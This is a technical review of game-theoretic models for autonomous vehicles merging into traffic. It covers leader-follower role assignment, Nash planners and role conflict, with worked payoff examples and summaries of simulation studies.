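# Game-theoretic role assignment and cooperative merging for autonomous vehicles, and whether such models need learning to adapt

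## The merging problem and the games used to describe it

Game-theoretic merging is an approach to automated driving that treats two cars competing for one gap as players in a game. Each driver has a few possible actions, and each driver's result depends on what both do. Traffic engineers were using such games by the late 1990s to describe human drivers at motorway on-ramps. Designers of autonomous vehicles have since adopted them to decide what the vehicle should do. This is harder, because a description of traffic can be useful even if it is wrong about some drivers.

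### The ramp, the gap and the other driver

At an on-ramp, joining traffic runs in an auxiliary lane beside the motorway until that lane ends. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) labels the start of this lane O and its end P, and cars must merge at some point M between them. Motorway traffic is usually faster than ramp traffic, so the merging car normally accelerates while its driver looks for a gap. A usable gap has enough room both in front of the car (the lead gap) and behind it (the lag gap). If either is too short, the driver can wait for another gap, but will have less lane left in which to merge.

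The lag gap depends on the mainline driver behind the merging car, who generally has priority and may keep going at the same speed or slow down to make room. This choice hardly matters in light traffic, but in dense traffic it can determine whether the merge is possible. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulated 10 to 14 cars on 150 metres of road, moving at about 5 metres per second, with some gaps under 2 metres, which are too small for a car to enter until a mainline driver widens them.

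If the merging car's planning software forecasts every other car at constant speed, the forecast stays the same whatever the merging car does. A closed gap therefore stays closed in the forecast, and the best plan is to wait. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020) gives the example of a car that comes up behind a parked fire truck with another car alongside. Under a constant-speed forecast, the first car can only slow down until the next lane is empty, even if the other driver would have let it in. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

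Bouton and colleagues ran several planners through 1,000 simulated merges each and counted a time-out whenever the car had not merged after 50 seconds. A planner that assumed no mainline driver would ever yield took the longest and timed out most often, and it still collided in far more than 1% of runs. A planner that assumed everyone would yield was the quickest, but it also collided often. The same planner, given each simulated driver's true willingness to yield, had no collisions, though it still timed out in a fair number of runs.

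Predictions more sophisticated than constant speed can also ignore how other drivers react to the merging car. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) used a learned predictor that produces several possible futures for each surrounding car. When the predictor ignored the merging car's own plan, the car completed 37.5% of merges into an occupied adjacent lane, and an on-ramp merge took 11.5 seconds. When the predictor made a separate forecast for each plan under consideration, and the planner weighed the uncertainty in those forecasts, the car completed 75% of the lane merges, and the on-ramp merge took 8.28 seconds. These are small simulations (the paper gives 20 runs per scenario, though the merge rates come out in sixteenths), but the direction agrees with the older result. Three simpler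 planners that allowed for the other driver's reaction, but handled the uncertainty about it less fully, crashed in 15 to 25% of the on-ramp runs because they relied too heavily on the approaching car giving way.

A merging car needs a model in which its action and the mainline driver's action each depend on the other, and game theory provides one.

### Players, payoffs and one worked example

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player in every combination of actions. In driving, the payoff is a number that combines safety, time and comfort, though what goes into it varies a good deal between models. In one model that Kang and Rakha (2020) describe in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, the merging driver aims to spend as little time as possible in the acceleration lane, subject to safety, and the mainline driver aims to keep a steady speed.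 Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, add a number between 0 and 1 for each driver's aggressiveness, which shifts the payoffs.

A merging game usually needs only two cars. Ten cars with two actions each have 1,024 joint choices, so designers make assumptions to reduce the number. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the vehicles are queued in the order they enter the merging area, and the automated car plays only against its neighbours in that queue.

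The smallest useful merging game has the same structure as the one Geary and colleagues use for the fire-truck case. The merging car chooses to go ahead of the mainline car or behind it, and the mainline car chooses to yield or continue. The table lists the merging car's payoff first, and the sizes of the two penalties are illustrative.

| | Mainline car yields | Mainline car continues |
|---|---|---|
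| **Merging car goes ahead** | 1, 0 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging car goes behind** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

Each driver would rather go first. Being second costs a little, hesitating together costs more, and both going risks a crash.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no driver gains by changing only their own. If U₁ is the merging car's payoff and U₂ is the mainline car's, a pair of actions (a\*, b\*) is an equilibrium when U₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ U₁(a, b\*) for every alternative a, and U₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ U₂(a\*, b) for every alternative b. Ahead/yield is an equilibrium because the merging car's payoff would drop from 1 to −1 if it went behind, and the mainline car's would drop from 0 to −10 if it continued. Behind/continue is an equilibrium for the same reason. The game therefore has two equilibria in definite actions ("pure" equilibria). Each driver prefers a different one, and the payoffs don't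 determine which will occur.

In some merges, one action is best for a driver whatever the other driver does. Game theorists call such an action dominant, and a driver who has one doesn't need to predict the other's behavior. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, give an example in which a vehicle's payoff is 2 or 5 for yielding and 1 or 3 for accelerating, depending on what the other vehicle does. Yielding is better in both cases. Lin and Tian add that dominant actions are rare in real traffic.

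The example also has a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. If the mainline car yields with probability y, the merging car's average payoff is y − 10(1 − y) = 11y − 10 for going ahead and −y for going behind. These are equal at y = 5/6. If the merging car goes ahead with probability p, the mainline car's average payoff is p − 1 for yielding and 1 − 11p for continuing. These are equal at p = 1/6. At these values, neither driver can gain by changing their own probability, so the pair is an equilibrium.

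In the mixed equilibrium, both cars go 1 time in 36, both wait 25 times in 36, and exactly one goes in the remaining 10. Each driver averages −5/6, less than the 0 that the second car gets in either pure equilibrium, so even a driver who always had to give way would be better off under a fixed rule. A larger crash penalty makes the hesitation worse. If the penalty is −100 instead of −10, each car goes with probability 1/51, and both wait 96% of the time. Although drivers don't literally choose at random, the mixed equilibrium is a reasonable description of many encounters between drivers who have no shared idea of who should go first. It also shows that a planner can take full account of the other driver and still freeze.

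Rapoport (1967), in *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr*, had already classified games with this ordering of payoffs. If only the ranking of outcomes counts, there are 78 distinct two-player, two-action games, and the players' interests conflict in only four of the symmetric ones. In the one he named "leader", both players start from the cautious outcome, which here is behind/yield. If only one player moves away from it, both gain and the mover gains more, but if both move, both lose.

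Something outside the payoff table has to break the tie. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists conventions, precedence and focal points (solutions that stand out to both sides without discussion). A Stackelberg game breaks the tie by having one player, the leader, choose first and the other, the follower, make the best reply. The leader picks the action a that maximises U₁(a, R(a)), where R(a) is the follower's best reply to a. If the merging car leads, it goes ahead, because the mainline car would answer that by yielding (worth 1 to the merging car) but would answer going behind by continuing (worth 0). If the mainline car leads, the same reasoning ends in behind/continue. Leader and follower refer to the order of choice, not to position on the road. With the payoffs in this example the leader also takes the gap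 first and the follower gives way, but with other payoffs a leader might prefer to go behind. The calculation is easy once the roles are given, but how a model assigns them and what happens when two cars assign them differently are separate problems.

The games so far are non-cooperative, meaning that the players cannot make binding agreements. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) contrasts von Neumann and Morgenstern's earlier theory, which studied the coalitions that players can form, with Nash's own, in which each participant acts independently. In a cooperative game, the players can make binding agreements and divide the joint gain. In the example, either orderly outcome has a joint payoff of 1, compared with −5/3 in the mixed equilibrium, so an agreement raises the pair's joint payoff by 8/3. They must still decide who gets the larger share. Connected vehicles, which exchange messages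 by radio with each other or with roadside equipment, are the natural candidates for such agreements.

A human driver who brakes to let someone in is cooperative in the everyday sense but not in the game-theoretic sense, because the driver has made no agreement with the other driver. Models of this behavior are nearly always non-cooperative games.

### Kita's model

The standard early reference is Kita's *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (1999). Many earlier studies had looked only at how through traffic affects the merging car. Kita pointed out that through cars often respond, typically by moving to the adjacent lane, and modelled the two drivers as players in a two-person, non-zero-sum, non-cooperative game in which each forecasts the other's action. He compared the model with videotaped traffic. Kita specifies mixed strategies in *Game theoretical analysis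 of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*. According to the *1998 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, the project tied the payoffs to driving conditions so that the model could also account for when and where along the ramp drivers merge or give way. The 2026 survey credits Kita with showing that game theory explains human merging better than fixed gap thresholds do, a stronger claim than he makes in his abstract. Kang and Rakha object that the model assumes that drivers have perfect information and that speeds stay constant during the merge, and Yoo and Langari object that it leaves out uncertainty about what the other driver will do.

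### Static games and five degrees of adaptation

The objections to Kita's model raise the question of how much a game may change while the car is driving. In this report, a static game model is one whose players, actions, payoffs and roles are fixed before the drive and not revised from what the car observes. Game theorists instead call a game static when everyone chooses once and at the same time, and Geary and colleagues use the word in this sense for their payoff table. A dynamic game, which unfolds over many time steps, can still be static in this report's sense, because its payoffs and roles can be fixed in advance even if its solution prescribes a reaction to every position the cars can reach.

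"Fixed payoffs" means that the payoff formula is fixed. The numbers in the table may still change as the cars move, because the formula uses their distances and speeds.

Adaptation then comes in five degrees:

| Degree | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing: the car decides once and carries the decision out | Never |
| Replanning | The positions and speeds that go into the same game | Every fraction of a second |
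| Online estimation | A belief about a few unknowns, such as the other driver's role or aggressiveness | During the encounter |
| Payoffs fitted offline | The weights in the payoff formula | Before the drive, from recorded traffic |
| Trained policy | The parameters of a rule that turns observations into actions | Before the drive, mostly in simulation |

Replanning usually takes the form of model predictive control (MPC), in which the car plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again. Geary and colleagues plan over 4 seconds and replan every 0.4 seconds. If the mainline car suddenly speeds up, the next plan starts from a shorter gap and a higher speed, and that is often enough. The planner does not use the burst of speed as evidence that this driver will refuse to yield. Replanning can also make a car switch back and forth between two nearly equal options.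 Kang and Rakha address this by modeling the merge as a repeated game with cumulative payoffs, so that a small fluctuation no longer reverses an earlier decision.

Online estimation uses the burst of speed as evidence. Bouton and colleagues estimate the probability θ that each mainline driver is cooperative. After each observation, they use Bayes' rule to update θ to θP₁ / (θP₁ + (1 − θ)P₀), where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities of that observation from a cooperative and an uncooperative driver. In the 2×2 example, the merging car should go only if its estimate of the chance that the mainline car will yield is above 5/6. If that estimate starts at 1/2 and the mainline car then eases off in a way that is ten times as likely from a driver who means to yield as from one who does not, the estimate rises to 10/11. The merging car should then go, even though the payoffs have not changed.

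Fitting payoffs offline improves the game, but the payoffs stay fixed once the car is on the road. Kang and Rakha's model, fitted to recorded American motorway traffic, predicted about 86% of the drivers' choices correctly.

A trained policy may contain no explicit game. According to the 2026 survey, multi-agent reinforcement learning finds policies by trial and error, while game-theoretic methods compute or approximate an equilibrium. Bouton and colleagues trained a small neural network on three million simulated examples. Its parameters stayed fixed after training, but it still responds to what the other cars do. Degrees of adaptation can also be combined. When the network also received the running probability θ, its collision rate fell from 2% to about 0.6%.

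Papers differ on whether to call online estimation "learning", although nearly everyone would use the word for a trained policy and hardly anyone would use it for the first two degrees. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023) applies it both to inferring other drivers' objectives on the road and to fitting them beforehand. *LUCIDGames* (2020) calls the on-road task estimation and contrasts it with methods that recover objectives from historical data. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022) use "learning" in their title, *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, but their abstract describes an "adaptive" solver that performs maximum likelihood estimation. Terms for offline fitting also vary, since traffic engineers such as Kang and Rakha say that they calibrate a model where a machine-learning researcher would say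 that they train it.

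## How a model decides which car leads

In the example game, the leader is the car that goes first, so assigning that role in effect decides the order. Cars can agree on roles by radio, or a car can try to estimate the other driver's role from how that driver's car moves. When cars do neither, designers have given the lead to the car that is changing lanes, derived it from right-of-way rules, let each car pick its role as a move in the game, or left roles out and searched for a Nash equilibrium.

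### The lane-changer leads

Yoo and Langari's merging model makes the merging car the leader in every encounter. Their companion paper on optional lane changes, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020), explains that the lane-changer moves first because a driver who wants to change lanes works out how the others would respond before acting. The others then make room or hold their speed to keep the car out.

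In the merging model, each car can go left or go straight. Going left moves the merging car onto the mainline and the mainline car into the next lane. Slowing down is not one of the mainline car's moves in the game, because a separate controller handles its speed.

Each payoff is a benefit minus a penalty. The benefit is the free distance ahead in the lane the driver would end up in, capped at a visibility limit that depends on the driver's aggressiveness q. The penalty depends on the move:

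- For changing lanes, it is D + v_r·T(q) − d_r, where D is the length needed for the manoeuvre, v_r is how much faster the car behind in the new lane is travelling, T(q) is a prediction time, and d_r is the distance to that car.
- For a merging car that stays in its lane, it is D + v·T(q) − d_e, where v is the car's speed and d_e is the distance left before the lane ends. A mainline car that stays in its lane pays no penalty.

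Aggressive drivers get a short T and cautious drivers a long one. If D is 10 metres and the car behind is closing at 5 metres per second, the lane-change penalty reaches zero at a lag gap of 17.5 metres when T is 1.5 seconds, and at 25 metres when T is 3 seconds.

The end-of-lane term works the same way. At 20 metres per second and T = 1.5 seconds, it equals 40 − d_e. Staying in the lane earns a bonus of 60 with 100 metres left and a penalty of 30 with 10 metres left. The merging car's incentive to merge therefore grows as the lane runs out, even though the formula and the roles stay the same.

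The leader rates each move by the worst outcome it could get from the follower's best replies, and if two moves tie, it picks the safer one. If the solution is not to merge yet, the merging car plays a second game with predicted positions to decide whether to speed up or slow down, which may change the mainline car it competes with. The model solves the game again at regular intervals but never reassigns the leader role.

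Yoo and Langari simulated a 100-metre merging area with five mainline cars at 80 km/h and a merging car that started at 70 km/h. In one layout, the aggressive and normal versions of the merging car overtook the nearest competitor and merged ahead of it, while the cautious version slowed down and merged further back. The single model thus produced different driving styles, as intended. However, the mainline cars held preset speeds and never changed lanes, so the leader predicted the follower's response but the follower could not actually respond.

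In a second set of simulations, the mainline car had its own game-based driver model. When that car was very aggressive, it typically forced the merging car to slow down or changed lanes itself. If the mainline car passed, the merging car had to look for another gap. Being the leader did not guarantee going first, because waiting could still have the better payoff. All of these results come from simulations from 2020 or earlier, with no recorded merges for comparison.

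Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, object that most methods make the automated car the leader without a clear reason. On a motorway, the mainline driver generally has priority, which is a reason to make a merging automated car the follower instead. A leader's advantage also depends on the other driver accepting the role of follower. Yoo and Langari object that the other driver in Kita's model may not act as the game prescribes, but the same objection applies to their own model.

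### Roles from right-of-way rules

Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, take the roles from rules that drivers already know. They wrote the model to simulate traffic for testing autonomous cars. For each pair of cars, it goes through four steps and stops at the first that names a leader:

1. If both cars are inside the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads.
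2. If at least one car is still outside, the one closer to its entrance leads. A car that is already inside has a negative distance, so it leads a car that is still approaching.
3. If the cars come from adjacent roads, the one on the right leads.
4. If one car is going straight and the other is turning, the one going straight leads.

In the first two steps, "closer" means closer by more than a threshold δ, because drivers judge distances imperfectly. If two cars face each other, arrive together and both turn left, none of the four steps assigns a leader. Each car then treats itself as the follower, which is safe but can leave both waiting.

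Both cars can observe every input, so they should agree if they apply the list to the same measurements. But a ramp would need a different list, because where ramps join from the right, step 3 would break a tie in favor of the ramp car, even though mainline traffic usually has priority. Li and colleagues leave merging to future work.

Pairwise rules can also contradict each other once there are more than two cars. If four cars reach a four-way intersection at the same moment, each yields to the car on its right. Car 1 leads car 2, car 2 leads car 3, car 3 leads car 4, and car 4 leads car 1. No car leads all the others, so all four stop.

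Li and colleagues copy what human drivers seem to do in this situation, edging forward to see what happens. When all the cars at the front have stopped and none plans to move, each one applies its smallest possible acceleration with some probability. If one car moves alone, it is soon closer than the rest by more than δ, and step 2 makes it the leader. In a simulation with eight cars, one car edged forward and crossed, and the others followed in clockwise order.

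A higher probability of moving ends the wait sooner but makes simultaneous moves much more common. If each of four cars moves with probability 0.1, exactly one moves in 29% of time steps, and two or more move together in 5%. At 0.25, the figures are 42% and 26%.

### A follower that assumes the worst

Once the roles are set, Li and colleagues use a leader-follower rule that differs from a Stackelberg game. A Stackelberg leader can influence the follower's action, because the follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. Li and colleagues point out that drivers react with a delay, so the follower can only respond to the leader's action in the next time step.

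Their follower therefore picks the action b\* with the best worst case, meaning the b that maximises the minimum of its payoff U_F(a, b) over every action a the leader might take. The leader anticipates this choice and picks the a that maximises its own payoff U_L(a, b\*).

In the 2×2 example, when the mainline car is the follower, its worst-case payoff is −1 if it yields and −10 if it continues, so it yields. The merging car then gets 1 by going ahead or −1 by going behind, so it goes ahead. When the merging car is the follower, its worst-case payoff is −10 if it goes ahead and −1 if it goes behind, so it goes behind and the mainline car continues. Both results match the Stackelberg solutions. If both cars act as followers, the merging car goes behind, the mainline car yields, and each gets −1.

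The rules can also lead to different choices. Suppose the gap is awkward and going ahead is worth −0.5 to the merging car instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. A Stackelberg leader goes behind, because it expects the mainline car to continue in response, which gives the merging car 0. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the merging car expects the mainline car to yield whatever the merging car does. Going behind would then make both cars hesitate, which is worth −1, so it goes ahead for −0.5. The merging car cannot let the mainline car through, because the follower has committed to caution without waiting to see what the leader does.

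In effect, the follower chooses first and the leader responds. Li and colleagues show that if the leader were the cautious one instead, the equations would be the same with the two labels swapped. They made the follower cautious so that the leader can take the bolder action, which fits the rule that the car with priority goes first.

With more than two cars, each car scores each of its possible actions against every other car separately, as leader or follower depending on the pair. It keeps the lowest score for each action and takes the action whose lowest score is highest. Each car's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of cars.

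Li and colleagues generated random intersections with three, four or five roads and 2 to 10 cars, and ran 100 simulations for each combination. A run succeeded if every car got through within 60 seconds without a collision. With 2 or 4 cars, no runs failed at three- or four-way intersections. With up to 10 cars, the success rate stayed above 90% at those intersections and fell to 84% at five-way ones. With 6 cars at a four-way intersection, about 3% of runs failed, compared with almost 50% under an older scheme in which cars chose between "stop" and "go" from payoff tables that ignored how cars move. Most collisions came from two or more cars edging forward at the same time.

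All the cars in those runs used the same rules. In a separate pair of three-car runs, Li and colleagues mixed such cars with simulated drivers who ignore right of way and estimate how cautious everyone else is. In one run, a car with priority was waiting for a third car. The driver who should have yielded to it mistook the wait for timidity and went first. Because the car with priority kept replanning, it held back until the way was clear. This is a single simulated case at low speed, and it doesn't show what would happen if both cars had already been moving into the same space.

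### Each car picks its own role

In *A Game Theory Based Ramp Merging Strategy for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Liao, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), each car's move in the game is to choose the role of leader or follower. If both choose the same role, the cost is infinite. Otherwise, each car's cost depends on whether it leads or follows, and the automated car recalculates these costs at every time step.

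A mainline car's cost is a collision risk plus a mobility cost. The collision risk combines the time to collision with the time gap between the cars, using 3 seconds as the reference value. The mobility cost is (1 − tanh(Δv/v))/2, where v is the car's speed and Δv is the change in speed that the role requires. Slowing by 2 metres per second raises this cost from 0.5 to 0.55 at 20 metres per second, but to 0.69 at 5 metres per second. The car is therefore less likely to give way in slow traffic.

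A ramp car has an extra term for the end of the ramp: (1 − tanh(h/3))/2, where h is the number of seconds until the ramp ends at the current speed. The simulated merging zone was 89 metres long, so a car entering it at 20 metres per second would start with a value of about 0.05. The value rises to 0.12 with 3 seconds left and to 0.5 at the end. The ramp car averages this term with its collision risk, then adds the mobility cost.

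Liao and colleagues intend the term to express a growing desire to merge. In their formula, however, h depends on the current distance and speed, so the term adds the same amount to the costs of leading and following and cannot change which is lower. The averaging does halve the weight of the ramp car's collision risk relative to its mobility cost. This makes the ramp car accept more collision risk than a mainline car, by a fixed amount along the whole ramp. Yoo and Langari's end-of-lane term does create urgency, because it applies only to staying in the lane.

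Against a human-driven car, the automated car takes whichever role costs it less, assuming that the human will take the other. Two connected cars instead choose the order with the lower combined cost. In the 2×2 example, the merging car compares 1 for leading with 0 for following, and leads. A mainline driver who reasons the same way also leads. The table gives a clash infinite cost, but this doesn't prevent one because neither car's comparison includes that cell.

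Liao and colleagues tested the method on a model of a real on-ramp in Riverside, California. A game engine drove the connected cars and a traffic simulator drove the human ones. They made 12 runs of 30 minutes, one for each combination of three traffic levels and four shares of connected cars. In the heaviest traffic, the average ramp speed was 9.07 metres per second with no connected cars, 13.61 with 30%, and 19.01 when every car was connected. Mainline speed also rose, from 14.32 to 17.28 and then 18.90.

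The runs with 30% connected cars come closest to testing the rule for cars that don't communicate, because about 70% of a connected car's rivals would be human-driven. But those rivals followed the simulator's standard driving rules and weren't playing a game. Liao and colleagues report speed and fuel but no collision counts, so their results don't show how often both cars tried to lead. Their abstract also mistakenly gives a fuel saving of up to 77%, when consumption fell from 167.5 to 77.24 grams per mile, a reduction of 54%.

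### Planning without roles

A Nash planner treats the two drivers as equals and searches for a pair of plans that neither driver would change alone. *ALGAMES* (2019), which presents a fast solver for such games, argues that this approach suits symmetric traffic better than a leader-follower model does. It adds that a Stackelberg game over whole trajectories becomes trivial if each car's cost depends only on its own path, because the leader can drive as if alone and leave the follower to avoid the collision. Lin and Tian note, however, that a Nash model of congested merging may miss courtesy unless the payoffs include it.

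The planner that Zhang and colleagues built at TU Delft reduces a merge to a small table of costs. The merging car's actions are sequences of decisions about which gap to aim for and whether to keep its lane, change lanes or probe by moving partway over. All the surrounding cars count as one player with two actions, "assert" and "yield". The planner simulates every combination of actions and scores the resulting trajectories for safety, speed, comfort and progress toward the target lane.

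The simulated mainline car uses a standard car-following formula, except that it multiplies its distance to the merging car by a factor that grows with the sideways distance between them. When the merging car is half a lane width to the side, the factor equals a parameter β. With β = 3, a merging car at that offset and 10 metres ahead is treated as 30 metres ahead, so the mainline car barely slows. A high β therefore represents "assert" and a low β represents "yield".

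If the table has several Nash equilibria, the planner takes the one with the lowest total cost for all the cars. If it has no pure-strategy equilibrium, the planner uses the Stackelberg solution with the merging car as follower. Choosing by total cost determines which car goes first, but it cannot settle the order in the 2×2 example, because ahead/yield and behind/continue both have a joint payoff of 1. Such ties are rare in real encounters, but a human driver, who does not see the table, may not agree with the order the planner chooses.

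The planner also keeps updating its estimate of how likely the mainline car is to yield, and multiplies the other cars' cost for each action by one minus the probability of that action. A likely action therefore gets a low cost, which can remove one of the equilibria. In the example, we can set the mainline car's costs to 11 minus its payoffs, which keeps them all positive. If the probability of yielding is above 55%, the only equilibrium left is ahead/yield, and below 34% it is behind/continue. Between those values both remain, and the planner chooses between them by total cost.

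These thresholds shift with the constant used to make the costs positive, although that constant would make no difference in an ordinary game. They also let the merging car go at values below 5/6, the threshold that a calculation of expected payoffs would give. Zhang and colleagues handle the remaining uncertainty in a second stage, which plans a branching trajectory. The car immediately carries out the first part, which has to suit every equilibrium the other driver might be following, while each later branch suits only one.

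In the 2×2 example, each of the two equilibria is also the Stackelberg solution with a different car leading, so choosing an equilibrium determines which car leads. The planner makes that choice from the costs of each encounter, whereas Yoo and Langari fix the leader in advance.

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner in simulations on recorded traffic from the INTERACTION dataset and compared it with their earlier version and other planners. They also contrast it with EPSILON, a planner that simulates the other cars in a similar way but uses hand-written criteria to pick a plan. They argue that such criteria can make the car too aggressive or too cautious when other drivers may behave in very different ways.

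*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) searches over whole paths and speed profiles. In a generalized Nash game, each driver's available actions depend on what the other does. In this model, a joint safety constraint rules out any pair of trajectories that would collide. The constraint keeps every equilibrium that was already safe and can add new ones, because a driver can no longer consider moves into space that the other has taken.

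To find an equilibrium, Naidja and colleagues measure how far a pair of plans is from equilibrium. They add up the most each driver could gain by changing only their own plan, and this sum is zero at an equilibrium. In the 2×2 example without the safety constraint, the sum is 20 when both cars go (each could gain 10 by giving way), 4 when both wait, and 0 at the two equilibria, ahead/yield and behind/continue. They search for a pair with a sum of zero using a particle swarm, in which many candidate pairs move around and drift toward the best one found so far.

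The search took under 50 milliseconds on average over 100 runs, with 160 strategies per car. The sum it minimises is an estimate, because the program compares each plan with a random sample of alternatives, so a sum of zero means that no sampled alternative was better. Naidja and colleagues give no rule for choosing between equilibria. Both equilibria in the example have a sum of zero, so the swarm may settle on either.

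The system was tested on a closed track in Versailles, where an autonomous Renault Zoé and one human driver turned left across each other's paths at an intersection. In one scenario, the Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the human driver. In the other, the Zoé went first, but the human driver was still far away, so there was little doubt about the order. The tests show that the method runs on a real car in real time, but they did not compare it with another planner or include a merge.

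In other Nash planners, the equilibrium a car reaches depends on where its search starts. In *ALGAMES* (2021), a later paper on the same solver, each car computes an equilibrium from its own initial guess. In a simulated ramp merge where the two cars were deliberately given different guesses, they usually converged on the same equilibrium soon after the start, but sometimes they stayed on different ones. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020), Peters and Tomlin instead have a robot infer which equilibrium the people around it are aiming for, which is again a form of role estimation.

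Perfect symmetry is the hardest case for all of these planners. If two cars run the same program without randomness and start from mirror-image positions, they must choose the same action, so neither can go first while the other waits. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kataria, Yan and Liu tested this with one-tenth-scale cars at an intersection. Under the Nash controller, two cars that started level both yielded and stayed stopped, in simulation and on the track. Giving one car a 20-centimetre head start was enough to settle which went first.

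When the experimenters assigned one car to lead and the other to follow, the level start no longer caused a problem, and the leader went first. An assigned leader still gave way to a car that approached at constant speed and ignored it, because the predicted collision cost outweighed the role. When the other car approached fast and then braked, the assigned leader took the opening, while the Nash car and the assigned follower, which had already stopped, stayed where they were.

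## What happens when the cars disagree about who leads

If each car works out the roles for itself, the two may reach different answers. Role conflict, which Geary and colleagues call conflict, occurs when the players in a Stackelberg game don't agree on who leads and so reach different pure equilibria. In the 2×2 example, two cars that both act as leader each get −10, and two that both act as follower each get −1. The disagreement is harmless when both cars would choose the same equilibrium whoever led, and the definition excludes such cases.

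### A lane change with mismatched roles

Geary and colleagues simulated the fire-truck case to see how role conflict affects the outcome. Two cars start in adjacent lanes at the speed limit, and one has to change lanes. Each car picks the equilibrium that follows from its belief about the roles and keeps it for the whole run. It then plans a path for both cars, assuming the other has picked the same equilibrium, and follows its own path until it plans again.

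In the simulation, the cars started anywhere from level with each other to 6.9 metres apart, or one and a half car lengths. Beyond that distance, they could generally carry out their intentions without affecting each other. A run ended when both cars had done so, or after 10 seconds. A failed run, such as a crash, counted as the full 10 seconds.

| What the cars believe | What they do | Average time |
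|---|---|---|
| Both: the lane-changer leads | Lane-changer goes ahead, other car yields | 6.25 s |
| Both: the other car leads | Lane-changer goes behind, other car continues | 4.87 s |
| Each: "I lead" | Lane-changer goes ahead, other car continues | 9.89 s |
| Each: "the other leads" | Lane-changer goes behind, other car yields | 10.0 s |

Failures count as 10 seconds, so the last two averages mean that nearly every run with mismatched roles failed. When both cars led, they almost never finished safely. If both followed, they kept making room for each other, and neither used it. Replanning from the exact positions of both cars didn't help, because the mistake was in the choice of equilibrium, which stayed fixed.

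Even when the cars agreed on who led, they could still collide if the other car started ahead and the lane-changer was supposed to merge in front of it. The cars therefore need to agree on an order that suits their positions.

Geary and colleagues see two remedies. The cars can negotiate roles before the game starts, which requires some way to communicate, or the designer can reshape the payoffs so that both cars choose the same equilibrium whoever leads.

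### Payoffs that make the roles irrelevant

Geary and colleagues reshape the payoffs by letting each driver care about the other's result. Driver i has an altruism coefficient αᵢ between 0 (only their own payoff counts) and 1 (only the other driver's counts). If rᵢ is the driver's own payoff and rⱼ the other driver's, the altered payoff is

rᵢ\* = (1 − αᵢ)rᵢ + αᵢrⱼ.

In the 2×2 example, the merging car now values ahead/yield at 1 − α₁ and behind/continue at α₁. The mainline car values the same outcomes at α₂ and 1 − α₂, respectively. The payoffs for a crash and for mutual hesitation don't change, because both cars receive the same payoff in each of those outcomes.

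Suppose the merging driver has α₁ = 0.8 and the mainline driver has α₂ = 0.2. Both now prefer behind/continue to any other outcome, so the merging car goes behind the mainline car whichever driver is the leader. If both coefficients are 0.2, each driver still wants to go first, and the roles matter as much as before. The roles also matter if both are 0.8, because each driver then wants the other to go first.

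The Area of Conflict is the probability of role conflict when α₁ and α₂ are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It equals the share of the square of possible (α₁, α₂) pairs in which the cars are in role conflict. An ordinary Stackelberg game has an Area of Conflict of 1 because it ignores the coefficients. With the altered payoffs, the 2×2 example has an Area of Conflict of 0.5, because both drivers want to go first in a quarter of the square and both want to go second in another quarter.

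A driver's stake is how much more that driver gets in their preferred equilibrium than in the other one. If the two stakes are A and B, the score is 2AB/(A + B)², which is highest when the stakes are equal. In the example, both stakes are 1.

Geary and colleagues then point out a gap in the formula. It counts the other driver's raw payoff, but if the other driver is altruistic too, that driver's real payoff is also an altered one. Each altered payoff therefore depends on the other:

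r₁\* = (1 − α₁)r₁ + α₁r₂\*
r₂\* = (1 − α₂)r₂ + α₂r₁\*

Putting the second equation into the first gives r₁\* = (1 − α₁)r₁ + α₁(1 − α₂)r₂ + α₁α₂r₁\*. Collecting the r₁\* terms gives the payoff they call augmented altruism:

r₁\* = [(1 − α₁)r₁ + α₁(1 − α₂)r₂] / (1 − α₁α₂).

The formula for the other driver is the same with the labels swapped. It fails only if both coefficients are exactly 1.

With these payoffs, the merging car prefers to go ahead when 1 − α₁ > α₁(1 − α₂), or equivalently α₁ < 1/(2 − α₂). The mainline car prefers to continue when α₂ < 1/(2 − α₁). At least one of these conditions always holds, so the drivers can no longer both want to go second. If both failed, adding the reversed inequalities would give (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) < 0, which is impossible. The drivers can still both want to go first, and the area where they do is 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.386. In general, augmented altruism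 gives the lowest score of the methods compared as long as one stake is less than about three times the other.

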